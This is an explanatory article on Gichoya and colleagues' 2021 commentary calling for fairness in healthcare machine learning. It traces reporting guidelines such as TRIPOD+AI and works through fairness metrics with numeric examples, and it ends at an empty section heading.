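# "Equity in essence": Judy Gichoya and colleagues' 2021 call to operationalise fairness in healthcare machine learning

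## What the commentary argues and why it was written

*Equity in essence* (2021) is a short commentary on fairness in medical machine learning by Judy Wawira Gichoya, Liam McCoy, Leo Anthony Celi and Marzyeh Ghassemi. BMJ Health and Care Informatics received the manuscript on 22 November 2020 and published it on 28 April 2021. The authors use "machine learning for healthcare", or MLHC, to mean models that learn from health data to support care. Fairness requires that a model's errors and effects do not unjustly disadvantage some groups of patients. The authors mainly argue that fairness has to become part of the field's everyday practice, its data and its incentives. The subtitle's word "operationalise" means turning the principle into steps that someone must carry out and others can check.

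The four come from both medicine and computer science. Gichoya is a practising radiologist and informatician at Emory University who studies how algorithms fail in real clinics. Celi works in intensive care at a Boston hospital and on clinical data at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). At the time, McCoy was at the University of Toronto's medical faculty and Ghassemi held posts there in computer science and medicine. Their commentary makes an argument and reports no new model or patient data. Its main evidence is a table showing how little the field's guidelines covered fairness.

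### How a clinical model learns, and where bias gets in

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient, such as age or blood pressure, to estimate their risk, meaning the chance that they have a disease now or will develop it later. To build one, developers gather records of past patients for whom the answer, called the label, is already known. A training program then adjusts the model's internal weights until its predictions come close to the labels, usually on average across all the records. A hospital runs the finished model on new patients and often acts only on those whose predicted risk is above a cut-off.

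A model that performs well on average can still perform badly for a smaller group of patients. Suppose 95 of every 100 records come from one group and 5 from another, and the model gets 5% of the first group wrong and 30% of the second. Its overall error rate is 6.25%, which looks respectable, but it is wrong six times as often for the smaller group. Detecting this difference requires a subgroup analysis, which reports performance for each group separately.

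Medicine had this problem long before it had machine learning. The Framingham heart study produced its cardiovascular risk scores from an overwhelmingly white and male population, and the scores were then inaccurate when doctors applied them uncritically to Black patients. McCoy, Banja and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring machine learning for healthcare works for all*, tell that story alongside a modern counterpart, a melanoma detector that learned mostly from pictures of light skin. The dermatology researcher Roxana Daneshjou later tested several skin-cancer algorithms and found a significant drop in performance on darker skin, as Daneshjou told the trade outlet behind ConsultantLive's *Does Artificial Intelligence Worsen Health Care Disparities*. (None of those algorithms was in clinical use at the time.)

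More data from the missing group does not always help, because the records may reflect unequal care. UK Biobank, the British health research database, gives the example of patients from deprived areas, who tend to receive worse care than patients from wealthy ones. A model that learns from these records can copy the pattern and wrongly prioritise richer patients. Instruments can also be at fault. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* cites pulse oximetry, the fingertip measurement of blood oxygen, where an algorithm can be systematically less accurate for people with darker skin.

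Developers often want to predict something that nobody recorded, such as how ill a person is, so they use a recorded quantity that seems close enough, called a proxy label. If the proxy tracks the real thing better for some groups than for others, a model can predict the proxy accurately and still produce unfair results.

### The algorithm that predicted cost

The standard example of a bad proxy comes from Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues' *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Science, 2019). They examined a commercial algorithm that a large American hospital used to choose patients for a care programme with extra nursing and appointments. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and other patients above the 55th were referred to their own doctors, who considered whether to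 enrol them.

The researchers had the scores and health records of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. If the score measures need, two patients with the same score should be about equally sick, whatever their race. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same help.

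The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its developers built it to predict each patient's costs in the following year, assuming that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Daneshjou attributes the lower spending to barriers in access, housing and socioeconomic status. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked it only against costs would have missed the bias, which showed up only when someone compared the score with patients' health.

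Tech for Humanity Lab's *Addressing Bias in AI Healthcare*, from a group at Virginia Tech, reports that the share of Black patients among those picked for extra care rose from 17.7% to 46.5% once researchers replaced cost with direct measures of health. These widely circulated figures come from a different exercise, a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues swapped the White patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups at the margin were equally ill. The result measures how large the disparity was, rather than a change that any hospital observed.

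The other number, an 84% reduction in bias, came from work with the manufacturer. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million insured patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758. This was a reduction in the mismatch between score and illness. Nobody had measured outcomes, although dochobbs's teaching page, *Bias, Ethics, and the Training Data Problem*, calls it a drop in biased outcomes. It is still an impressive improvement from changing the label, and it makes the study an argument for fairness checks as well as a warning, because the problem was easy to fix once somebody had looked.

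It is less clear whether the industry learned the lesson. In June 2026, almost seven years after the study, the health policy organisation KFF released a podcast episode titled *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, in which Obermeyer and the host, Chip Kahn, discuss how far health care has come since then. The title suggests that the question is still open.

### Fairness and health equity are different things

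The 2021 commentary has "equity" in its title and "fairness" in its subtitle. People use the two words almost interchangeably, but fairness is a property of a model, or of the decisions people make with it, while health equity is a goal for care as a whole. Margaret Whitehead's 1992 definition, which the National Academy of Medicine's *It Matters How We Define Health Care Equity* adopts as a starting point, is that everyone should have "a fair opportunity to attain their full health potential". Differences in health violate that standard when they are avoidable and unjust, and no model can meet or violate it by itself.

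Equal model performance and health equity can each exist without the other. A model may work equally well for every group and still widen the gap in health if only well-resourced academic hospitals can get it. This example comes from *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review that treats a model's performance across groups, the fairness of the procedures around it, and access to it as separate problems for which different people are responsible. Of the 23 studies in the review, 18 engaged with at least one of these problems. Performance across groups got the most attention, but formal evaluation of it was limited.

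Conversely, a model might break the usual fairness rules and still do good. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) consider algorithms that learn from diverse data and perform better for patients in traditionally disadvantaged groups. By standard fairness metrics, which measure how differently a model treats or performs for different groups, such an algorithm is unfair to everyone else. Grote and Keeling defend its use anyway, arguing that moral assessment should not focus on the fairness of algorithmic decisions.

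This makes fairness hard to operationalise. The definition is also disputed. *What is Fair?* (2024), a review of the health literature, covers group-based, individual and causal definitions. And a field that met every fairness requirement could still leave health as unequal as before. But the objection is weaker than it first seems, because Grote and Keeling's algorithm and Obermeyer's both perform differently for different groups, and someone has to measure performance by group to know which kind a hospital has bought. So subgroup analysis is worth demanding even from people who disagree about what a fair result would look like.

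### An argument about timing

By late 2020 it was well known that medical algorithms can be biased, so Wawira Gichoya and colleagues did not need to prove it. They start from the observation that machine learning for healthcare (MLHC) was about to move from research papers into patient care. At the same time, expert groups were settling the guidelines for developing and reporting such models. Those guidelines covered technical questions at length but hardly addressed fairness. They argue that fairness should be written in while the guidelines are still easy to change, because a field that learns to work without checking for it will go on treating it as an afterthought.

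"Equity in essence" relies mostly on the prediction, rather than a finding, that if fairness is missing from guidelines now, it will be missing later. But committees do revise guidelines. One could even argue for waiting, because if experts can't agree on what fairness means, an early rule might lock in a poor definition.

The prediction is stronger for missing data than for missing checklist items, which a journal can add in any year. A research team can't go back and ask patients about their race or income after a study has closed, and a trial that enrolled too few patients from some group will never yield a reliable result for that group. Here the case for acting early seems to me hard to answer. The worry about locking in a bad definition is also weaker if the rule requires only disclosure, because researchers can report results by sex, age and ethnicity without committing to a particular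 theory of justice.

"Equity in essence" therefore calls for fairness to be an explicit part of how researchers build and report models, of the data that models learn from, and of the incentives that researchers work under. Different groups would have to act on each of these demands. Guideline groups and journal editors control what a paper must disclose. Hospitals and the curators of research datasets decide whose records exist and which sensitive attributes, such as race, sex and age, they contain. Funders, universities and conference organisers control most of the incentives. A well-intentioned developer can do something about how models are built and reported, a little about the data, and almost nothing about the incentives, which is a fair reason to address the call to a whole field.

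### From a list of principles to a demand for procedure

Three of the four authors, McCoy, Ghassemi and Celi, had made a broader case in the same journal a few months before, in a commentary written with John Banja of Emory's ethics centre. The journal accepted that commentary on 2 November 2020 and received the manuscript of *Equity in essence* twenty days later.

The earlier piece is more hopeful about the technology than its successor's title suggests. McCoy and colleagues begin with the poor state of medical evidence. They cite a British investigation which found that half of current treatments have unknown effectiveness and that another 10% remain in use despite being ineffective or even harmful. Poor evidence disproportionately harms the people whom research has left out, including women and patients outside rich countries. Refusing to use machine learning is therefore not a neutral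 choice. McCoy and colleagues grant that models can learn society's biases and pass them on "under the guise of algorithmic pseudo-objectivity". They answer that human judgement is arguably no easier to explain than a black-box model, particularly when a doctor has implicit biases, and that data science can help to expose such bias. They also respond to the usual worry about research on vulnerable groups by arguing that continued exclusion will not solve problems that exclusion caused.

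Gichoya and colleagues write that technical fixes to data cannot address structural inequity by themselves, and that simple "race correction" can do harm. They also argue that synthetic trials using large datasets should supplement, and never replace, efforts to recruit more diverse patients.

McCoy and colleagues had already outlined much of the 2021 call. They want fairness to be "structurally integral rather than addressed post hoc". Their table of recommendations covers seven areas, from diverse teams and funding for health records in underserved communities to data standards that include partners abroad. Its most concrete entries call for mandatory audits of how new MLHC tools affect marginalised and intersectional groups (people who belong to more than one such group), and for continued recording of the data those audits need. They also want MLHC to meet the standards of other healthcare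 interventions, including prospective validation, which means testing a tool on new patients as they come in.

The table doesn't assign responsibility for each item. It calls for mandates without specifying who should issue them or what should happen to a tool that fails its audit. The authors acknowledge this, writing that the onus falls on no single actor and listing universities, technology companies, health ministries, regulators, patient advocates, clinicians and data scientists as necessary partners. They may well be right, but a duty shared so widely is hard to enforce. *Equity in essence* improves on the table by examining the documents that already set out what researchers should do and asking why fairness is missing from them. This aim is less ambitious, and readers can check the result.

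Gichoya had no part in the 2020 commentary but brought a related concern. In December 2020, Gichoya gave a talk on the same theme, *Operationalising Fairness in Medical Algorithms: A grand challenge*, at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The talk presented the theme to people who build models, while the 2021 commentary, already submitted to the journal, was intended for people who run health systems. Gichoya's research on validating models in real clinical settings fits the shift from principle to procedure.

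Gichoya, McCoy and Celi later returned to the point about incentives. In *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* (Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues, 2024), they and their co-authors complained that the field still broadly rewards technical novelty over tangible, equitable impact.

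## Fairness in research reporting guidelines, 2021 and now

Researchers who publish a clinical prediction model in a medical journal often have to fill in a form from a reporting guideline. *Reporting guidelines for artificial intelligence in healthcare research* (Ibrahim, Liu and Denniston, 2021) defines a reporting guideline as a structured tool, developed by an explicit method, that specifies the minimum information researchers must report about a study. Gichoya and colleagues searched these guidelines for fairness.

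### How a checklist gets its force

Groups of researchers, editors and other interested parties write the guidelines, usually by survey and vote. The current guideline for prediction models is TRIPOD+AI, the successor to the 2015 TRIPOD guideline. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) describe in *TRIPOD+AI statement* how a small steering group drafted 65 candidate items from older checklists and the research literature. The group then ran a Delphi survey, in which experts rate each item anonymously, see how everyone else rated it, and rate again. Items went forward if at least 70% of respondents rated them desirable or essential. Twenty-eight people met online in July 2022 to discuss 17 of the surviving items, with a minute to vote on each.

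A guideline is not legally binding, but journal editors give it some force by naming it in their instructions to authors and expecting a completed checklist with each manuscript. Beside each item, the authors write where the manuscript reports it. In one completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, for example, the entry for study objectives reads "Introduction; paragraph4".

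The place of fairness in a reporting guideline matters. If fairness is a checklist item and an author leaves its box empty, an editor who knows nothing about fairness can see the gap and send the paper back. But an author can complete the whole checklist without reading a paragraph about fairness in the guideline's discussion section.

### What the 2021 table found

*Equity in essence* lists the field's main guidance in a table and notes how each document treated fairness. Editors of respiratory and critical care journals mentioned unfairness only in a supplement to their advice for authors on prediction models. The announcements of two planned guidelines, TRIPOD-ML (later renamed TRIPOD+AI) and STARD-AI, did not explicitly mention fairness.

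Those two announcements are the weakest evidence in the table because they were short notices of work that had barely begun. The STARD-AI notice, *Developing specific reporting guidelines for diagnostic accuracy studies assessing AI interventions* (2020), is two journal pages long, too short to cover most topics. Still, the commentary's argument was about timing, and unfinished guidelines were the best ones to criticise because they could still be changed.

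The finished guidelines are clearer evidence against the field. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020), known as SPIRIT-AI, covers the plan that researchers write before a trial starts. It did not explicitly mention fairness. This is arguably the most serious gap in the table, because the protocol is a team's last chance to decide to recruit more patients from some group or to record their ethnicity.

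Its sister guideline, CONSORT-AI, covers the write-up of a finished trial. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues set it out in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020), where they raised fairness in their discussion but not in any checklist item. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues such guidelines, lists some of CONSORT-AI's requirements in *New reporting guidelines for trials in artificial intelligence published*: the tool's intended use, how the trial team fitted it into the clinic, how they acquired the data, and how the tool contributes to decisions. A trial report could cover all of these without breaking down its results by sex or race.

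The remaining row is CLAIM, the checklist for AI in medical imaging, which discussed bias but did not clearly address differences between patient groups. The distinction matters because "bias" in statistics means any systematic error, including one that affects everybody equally. *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, describes datasets skewed by race, sex, age or social class and presents CLAIM as a step taken to reduce the risks. By Gichoya and colleagues' reading, the 2020 checklist was not specific enough to do that.

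### The guidelines since then

TRIPOD+AI, published in April 2024, differs most from what the table recorded. It has 27 items divided into 52 subitems, and Collins and colleagues identify 12 of the subitems as dealing with fairness.

Several items concern the data. Authors must describe known health inequalities between sociodemographic groups (item 3c) and how representative their data are (5a). They must also report whether they cleaned and checked the data similarly across groups (7), and whether their method of assessing the outcome was consistent across groups (8a). If assessing the outcome or a predictor required judgement, as when a radiologist labels a scan, they must describe the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics (8b and 9c). If they adjusted the model after testing it, they must report whether they did so for particular groups (12f).

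In the results, authors report differences across key demographic groups (20b) and the model's performance for key subgroups, with confidence intervals (23a). The interpretation has to cover fairness (25), and the limitations should cover problems such as an unrepresentative sample (26).

Item 23a is probably the most useful of these, largely because of the confidence intervals. Suppose a team tests a model on 1,000 patients, 50 of them from a minority group, and the model gets 15 of those 50 wrong. The error rate for this group is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 43%. A reader can see that the model may be failing this group and that the study was too small to establish how badly.

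Item 14, "Fairness", is weaker. Authors must describe "any approaches that were used to address model fairness and their rationale", but a team that used none need only say so. Item 23a lets authors choose which subgroups are "key". The separate 13-item checklist for abstracts does not mention fairness or subgroups, so a doctor who reads only the abstract may learn nothing about either.

It is hard to establish how much credit the 2021 commentary deserves. It appeared nine days into the first Delphi round, and Collins and colleagues cite it where they write that fairness was lacking or not explicitly stated in the 2015 version. But Ghassemi and Celi also sat on the Delphi panel, attended the consensus meeting and co-wrote the guideline, so they had more direct ways to make their case than a citation. The panel was not an obvious source of support for health equity. Of the 200 people who answered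 the second round, 179 were in Europe or North America, one was in Africa, and one gave ethics as a field of work.

STARD-AI, which covers studies of how accurately an AI test detects a condition, took longer. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published the finished version, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, in September 2025, more than five years after the announcement. According to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol whose team checked its plans against the guideline, STARD-AI has 40 items, including 14 new ones for AI and four revised from older ones. Authors now have to address algorithmic bias and fairness, which the announcement left out.

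CLAIM, which an expert panel updated in 2024, still includes an item on reporting the demographic and clinical characteristics of the cases in each part of the dataset. This information is necessary for judging fairness, but it does not show how well the model worked for each group. *PRIME 2.0*, a newer and narrower checklist for AI in heart imaging, has a section on bias and fairness. It says studies "must" identify, assess and report biases, including differences in image quality between patient groups and differences in who gets referred for a scan. This is firmer than TRIPOD+AI's request for "any approaches".

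The trial guidelines have changed least. In their 2024 list of available AI guidelines, Collins and colleagues still cited the 2020 papers for SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI. Each extends a general trial guideline, and new versions of both general guidelines appeared in 2025, which would be a natural occasion to add the missing fairness items.

| Document in the 2021 table | Fairness in 2021 | What followed | Fairness in the later document |
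|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory and critical care editors' guidance | Only in a supplement | TRIPOD+AI now covers prediction models in every specialty | As in the next row |
| TRIPOD-ML announcement | No explicit mention | TRIPOD+AI, Collins and colleagues, 2024 | 12 of 52 subitems, including performance by subgroup |
| STARD-AI announcement | No explicit mention | STARD-AI, Sounderajah and colleagues, 2025 | Authors address algorithmic bias and fairness |
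| CLAIM | Bias, but not clearly differences between groups | Updated in 2024 | Demographic characteristics of the cases |
| SPIRIT-AI | No explicit mention | 2020 version still the one listed in 2024 | As in 2021 |
| CONSORT-AI | In the discussion, in no item | 2020 version still the one listed in 2024 | As in 2021 |

*The TRIPOD-LLM Statement* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2024) has no counterpart in the 2021 table, because hardly anyone was then using large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in medicine. Collins and colleagues did not consider these models either. The statement has 19 main items and 50 subitems, 32 of which apply to every study. It lists biases that carry through into clinical decisions among the concerns such models raise. Gichoya, McCoy and Celi are among its authors, so all four people who wrote the 2021 commentary have since helped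 to write a guideline of the kind they criticised.

TRIPOD-LLM is also a "living" document. An expert panel plans to meet every three months to reword, merge, split or retire items in response to public comments and new research. This partly addresses the worry that an early fairness rule would lock in a poor definition, since the panel could replace a bad item within months. But journals would have to keep up with the changes, and the rules might change between the start of a study and its submission.

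### Have published papers changed?

The 2015 version of TRIPOD had little visible effect in the nine years before its replacement came out. Collins and colleagues cite 16 reviews of prediction studies to support their complaint that authors often leave out key details. This is discouraging, even though some machine learning researchers may have felt that the old version did not apply to them because it focused mainly on regression, the traditional statistical method.

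The best numbers on fairness specifically come from *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, which Rountree, Lin and colleagues first posted in March 2024. They looked for influential papers on cardiovascular disease and COVID-19 in journals with an impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) above 5. They took cardiovascular papers from 2013 to 2023 with more than 100 citations, and COVID-19 papers from 2021 to 2023 with lower citation thresholds. This left 23 cardiovascular papers and 22 on COVID-19.

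None of the 45 papers used a fairness metric. Rountree and colleagues had expected the COVID-19 papers to do better because researchers built those models well after fairness metrics existed. But 16 of the 45 (seven cardiovascular and nine COVID-19) compared the model's performance across subgroups in some way, so the figure of zero makes researchers look more indifferent to fairness than they were. Rountree and colleagues rightly reply that good performance on the usual measures does not guarantee fairness, although researchers disagree about which metric would show that a model is fair.

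Rountree and colleagues blame the data for much of the neglect of fairness. In the version they published in 2025, 92% of the cardiovascular studies with data on race or ethnicity drew more than half of their patients from a single group, but so would a perfectly representative sample of most countries. Stronger evidence is that 22 of the 23 cardiovascular studies came from the Global North. Missing data can't be the whole explanation, though, because researchers who had built separate models for men and women, and so had data on sex, did no fairness analysis either.

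The search took place in November 2023, five months before TRIPOD+AI came out, so it provides a baseline and can't test the new checklist. (Rountree and colleagues had called for TRIPOD to include fairness steps. Collins and colleagues published theirs the following month.)

Later reviews give only partial evidence. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, the 2026 review of 23 studies, identifies the study by Lupei and colleagues as having the clearest assessment of fairness across demographic groups. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* covers research up to August 2026 and scores how completely each study reports on fairness. However, it includes only studies that reported performance by subgroup, so it can't show how many researchers don't report it. A convincing test would compare papers from before and after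 April 2024, both at journals that require the completed checklist and at journals that only recommend it.

The length of the new guidelines may also make them less effective. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a 2026 review, says STARD-AI's length may discourage its use and notes that the guideline's effect depends on adoption by researchers, journals and regulators. Fairness items add to that length, and an author with 40 or 52 entries to complete may write only a line for each.

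### Ethics methods and the limits of disclosure

In *Ethics methods are required as part of reporting guidelines for artificial intelligence*, Sounderajah, McCradden and colleagues (2022) cite the 2021 commentary and argue that guidelines for healthcare AI should cover ethics methods as well as technical ones. There is a good case for this, because readers can't judge a decision that a model is fair enough to use without knowing how it was made, just as they can't judge a result without knowing the statistical methods used.

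TRIPOD+AI only partly covers ethics methods, although both Sounderajah and McCradden attended its consensus meeting. Its ethics item (17) requires the name of the committee that approved the study and a description of how patients consented. It comes closest to requiring an ethics method with the word "rationale" in its fairness item, which obliges researchers who addressed fairness to explain why they chose their approach.

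But a paper can comply fully with the checklist and still report an unfair model, such as one that fails badly for older women. Collins and colleagues state that the checklist is not a tool for appraising quality and does not prescribe how to build or test a model.

Worse, a compliant paper could make an unfair model look fair. Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that predicted healthcare costs. If its developers had written it up under TRIPOD+AI, they would have reported how accurately it predicted costs by race under item 23a, and the results would have looked reassuring. Item 8a, under which authors explain why they chose the outcome they predict, offers a better chance of catching the problem. A reviewer would still have to be alert enough to question the use of cost to stand for need, which is more likely if the paper also describes known inequalities in access to care.

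That algorithm was also a commercial product, and journal checklists don't apply to companies that never submit a paper. Collins and colleagues hope that regulators will use TRIPOD+AI when they review software, and that hospital staff will look for the same details before they buy it. Whether regulators can require companies to disclose those details depends on the law.

Choosing which groups to compare is also difficult. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, by Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, reviews 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI and argues that the usual focus on legally protected groups can miss patients who are at risk for reasons specific to one setting. A checklist that gives "sociodemographic" as its example of a key subgroup will tend to reinforce that focus. Gichoya also co-wrote the 2021 commentary, so at least one of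 its authors seems not to regard the standard subgroup table as enough.

The items are still useful, but they would do more good earlier in a study. Collins and colleagues recommend using the checklist early in the writing process, when the team has usually finished collecting data. They also urge funders to require a plan for TRIPOD+AI reporting in grant applications, which may matter more. If researchers know before recruitment that they will have to publish a confidence interval for each group, they have a reason to recruit enough people from the smaller groups.

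## How fairness in a clinical model is measured, and where measurement fails

Under TRIPOD+AI, authors report a model's performance for each key subgroup, but they choose which measure to use. In *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (2025), Matos, Van Calster and colleagues found 62 fairness metrics in the literature on clinical prediction, and the same model can pass one and fail another.

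### Five measures and a worked example

Consider a model that flags patients who probably have a disease. True positives (TP) are ill patients the model flags, and false negatives (FN) are ill patients it misses. False positives (FP) are healthy patients it flags, and true negatives (TN) are healthy patients it does not flag.

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags, or TP / (TP + FN). A model meets the "equal opportunity" criterion when its sensitivity is the same for every group. This criterion is a natural choice when a missed case is the worst error. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a serious condition that needs immediate treatment, where extra false alarms are easier to accept than extra misses.

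The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients the model flags, or FP / (FP + TN). A model satisfies "equalised odds" if its sensitivity and false positive rate are the same across patient groups. *What is Fair?* describes a team that used this standard for rapid COVID-19 screening in emergency departments, because missed infections led to too little monitoring and false alarms led to unnecessary tests.

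Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill, or TP / (TP + FP). Doctors notice it because it determines how often an alert is worth their time. If software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms has a lower positive predictive value for women in their forties, doctors may start to ignore its alerts for those women.

Calibration concerns the predicted risk behind the flag. A model is calibrated by group if, for every risk *r* and every group *a*,

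$$P(\text{ill} \mid \text{predicted risk} = r,\ \text{group} = a) = r$$

Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, one in ten should be ill, whichever group they belong to. This matters when treatment starts at a fixed risk. Matos and colleagues cite heart disease guidelines with cut-offs at 7.5% and 20%. A model that underestimates risk in one group will place some patients in that group below a cut-off when their true risk is above it.

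Suppose two groups have 1,000 patients each. The disease rate is 20% in group A and 10% in group B, and the model has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 100 |
| True positives | 160 | 80 |
| False negatives | 40 | 20 |
| False positives | 80 | 90 |
| True negatives | 720 | 810 |
| Sensitivity | 160/200 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |
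| False positive rate | 80/800 = 10% | 90/900 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 160/240 = 67% | 80/170 = 47% |

This model is fair by equalised odds, but its alerts are correct two times in three for group A and less than half the time for group B. Raising group B's predictive value to match group A's, at the same sensitivity, would allow only 40 false positives alongside group B's 80 true positives. The false positive rates would then be unequal, at about 4.4% (40/900) in group B and 10% in group A.

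The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. The definitions imply that

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\text{false positive rate}} \times \frac{\text{disease rate}}{1-\text{disease rate}}$$

where PPV is the positive predictive value. In words, an alert multiplies a patient's odds of being ill by a fixed factor, here 80%/10% = 8. Patients in group A start at odds of 1 to 4 and end at 2 to 1. Patients in group B start at 1 to 9 and end at 8 to 9. If the starting odds differ and the factor is the same, the final odds must differ too. For a model that catches anyone at all, the only ways out are equal disease rates or no false alarms in either group, and Grote and Keeling observe that equal rates are rare and perfect classifiers unattainable.

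Calibration has a similar problem. A calibrated model's average prediction for each group equals that group's disease rate, so healthy people in the group with more disease also tend to get higher scores, and more of them cross any given cut-off.

The last measure, net benefit, puts a price on false alarms:

$$\text{net benefit} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{disease rate} - \text{false positive rate} \times (1 - \text{disease rate}) \times w$$

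The weight *w* is the odds at the risk where treatment becomes worthwhile. If doctors would treat at a 20% risk, *w* is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so four false alarms offset one case caught. Subgroup net benefit is net benefit calculated separately for each group. Per 1,000 patients, the example model's net benefit is 160 − 80 × 0.25 = 140 in group A and 80 − 90 × 0.25 = 57.5 in group B.

Even a perfect model would score only 100 in group B, because there is less disease to find, so the gap is less alarming than it looks. It is more useful to compare the model with treating nobody, which scores zero, and treating everybody, which scores zero in group A and −125 in group B. This comparison shows that the model helps both groups, which sensitivity or predictive value alone can't show. If developers could cut group B's false alarms to 40 without missing more cases, its net benefit would rise to 70 and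 group A's would stay the same, even though the change would violate equalised odds.

### Which of the 62 to use

Matos and colleagues, who include Celi, Gichoya and Gary Collins (the first author of TRIPOD+AI), screened 820 records for their review and included 41 studies, more than half of which they found by following up references. Of the 62 metrics, 60 compare groups and two compare individuals. Only 18 were made for healthcare, and just one, subgroup net benefit, measures clinical utility. (The review has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*, and the abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer (2026) gives the number of healthcare metrics as 19.) Many of the others came from computer science, where researchers often test them on credit scores or predictions of reoffending.

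Matos and colleagues complain that definitions are unclear. Equalised odds, for example, has been defined in two ways. *What is Fair?* uses the usual meaning, equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. Hoche and colleagues define it as equal AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Two groups can have the same AUROC but quite different error rates at the cut-off a hospital uses, so a paper that reports equalised odds without a formula may leave readers unsure which definition it uses.

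Matos and colleagues advise developers to start by asking whether the labels are trustworthy. A biopsy is a reliable label for prostate cancer, so developers can compare how accurately a model predicts biopsy results in each group. Where the label is suspect, as cost was in Obermeyer's study, they can instead compare the share of each group that the model flags, which requires no labels. Developers should interpret this comparison carefully, because if 20% of group A and 10% of group B have a condition, even a perfect model would flag different shares. Matos and colleagues prefer a version that compares patients who are alike in legitimate respects, such as their other illnesses.

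For models with good labels, they recommend comparing AUROC and calibration, with a separate calibration plot for each group. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are informative if authors report both at a clinically justified cut-off. They advise against using the popular equalised odds measure as a single combined number because it does not distinguish between two kinds of error. They also reject gaps in overall accuracy, which count a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

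They also recommend subgroup net benefit, on the condition that the benefit lies mainly in true negatives, meaning healthy people whom the model spares an intervention. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2025) formulated it this way. This measure comes closest to what patients care about, but someone still has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each case caught, and patients and their doctors may disagree about that.

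These ratings are expert judgements. Matos did the search and the data extraction alone, and the team ran no simulations to see how the metrics behave. They acknowledge the lack of quantitative analysis and say that net benefit needs more testing. Still, the advice is much more specific than anything in the reporting guidelines.

Of the 467 studies in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, 435 assessed fairness between groups, and 346 of those compared some measure of performance. All 467 used retrospective data, which is enough to calculate error rates but can't show what happens to patients once doctors begin to act on a model's advice.

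Brain imaging lends some support to Mahamadou and colleagues' worry about the usual choice of groups. In *Fairboard*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models that outline brain tumours on scans from 648 patients. Age and sex had small effects on accuracy. Tumour type and the extent of surgery had much larger effects, and results were markedly worse for patients who had only had a biopsy. Newer models tended to perform more evenly across patients, although none was guaranteed to. Some of the variation between patients presumably arises because some tumours are harder to outline. Patients with those tumours still get worse results, which a table split by sex and age would hardly show.

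### Why deleting race is not enough

Deleting the race field from a database does not solve these problems for X-rays, because the images still contain information about race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), including Celi and Ghassemi, trained models to identify patients' self-reported race from images, which radiologists generally can't do. On chest X-rays from datasets that the models had not been trained on, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave 0.55. The models still performed well on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

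The same may be true of much simpler data. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Heart ultrasound is a partial exception. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicted age and sex well but race much less accurately, and attributed the race predictions to other characteristics that differ between racial groups. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model that relies on a stand-in for race can treat patients just as unequally.

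Leaving sensitive attributes out of a model can make it less fair. Matos and colleagues describe a study of nearly 40,000 American glaucoma patients, in which models predicted who would need surgery within a year. The gap between the sexes in predicted surgery was 0.134 without sensitive attributes and 0.038 with them. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues built diabetes models from the records of 477,558 people in UK Biobank and found that including ethnicity improved the net benefit for Asian and Black patients. These results suggest that developers should test models with and without sensitive attributes, though they don't show that race belongs in every model.

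### Fair in one hospital, unfair in the next

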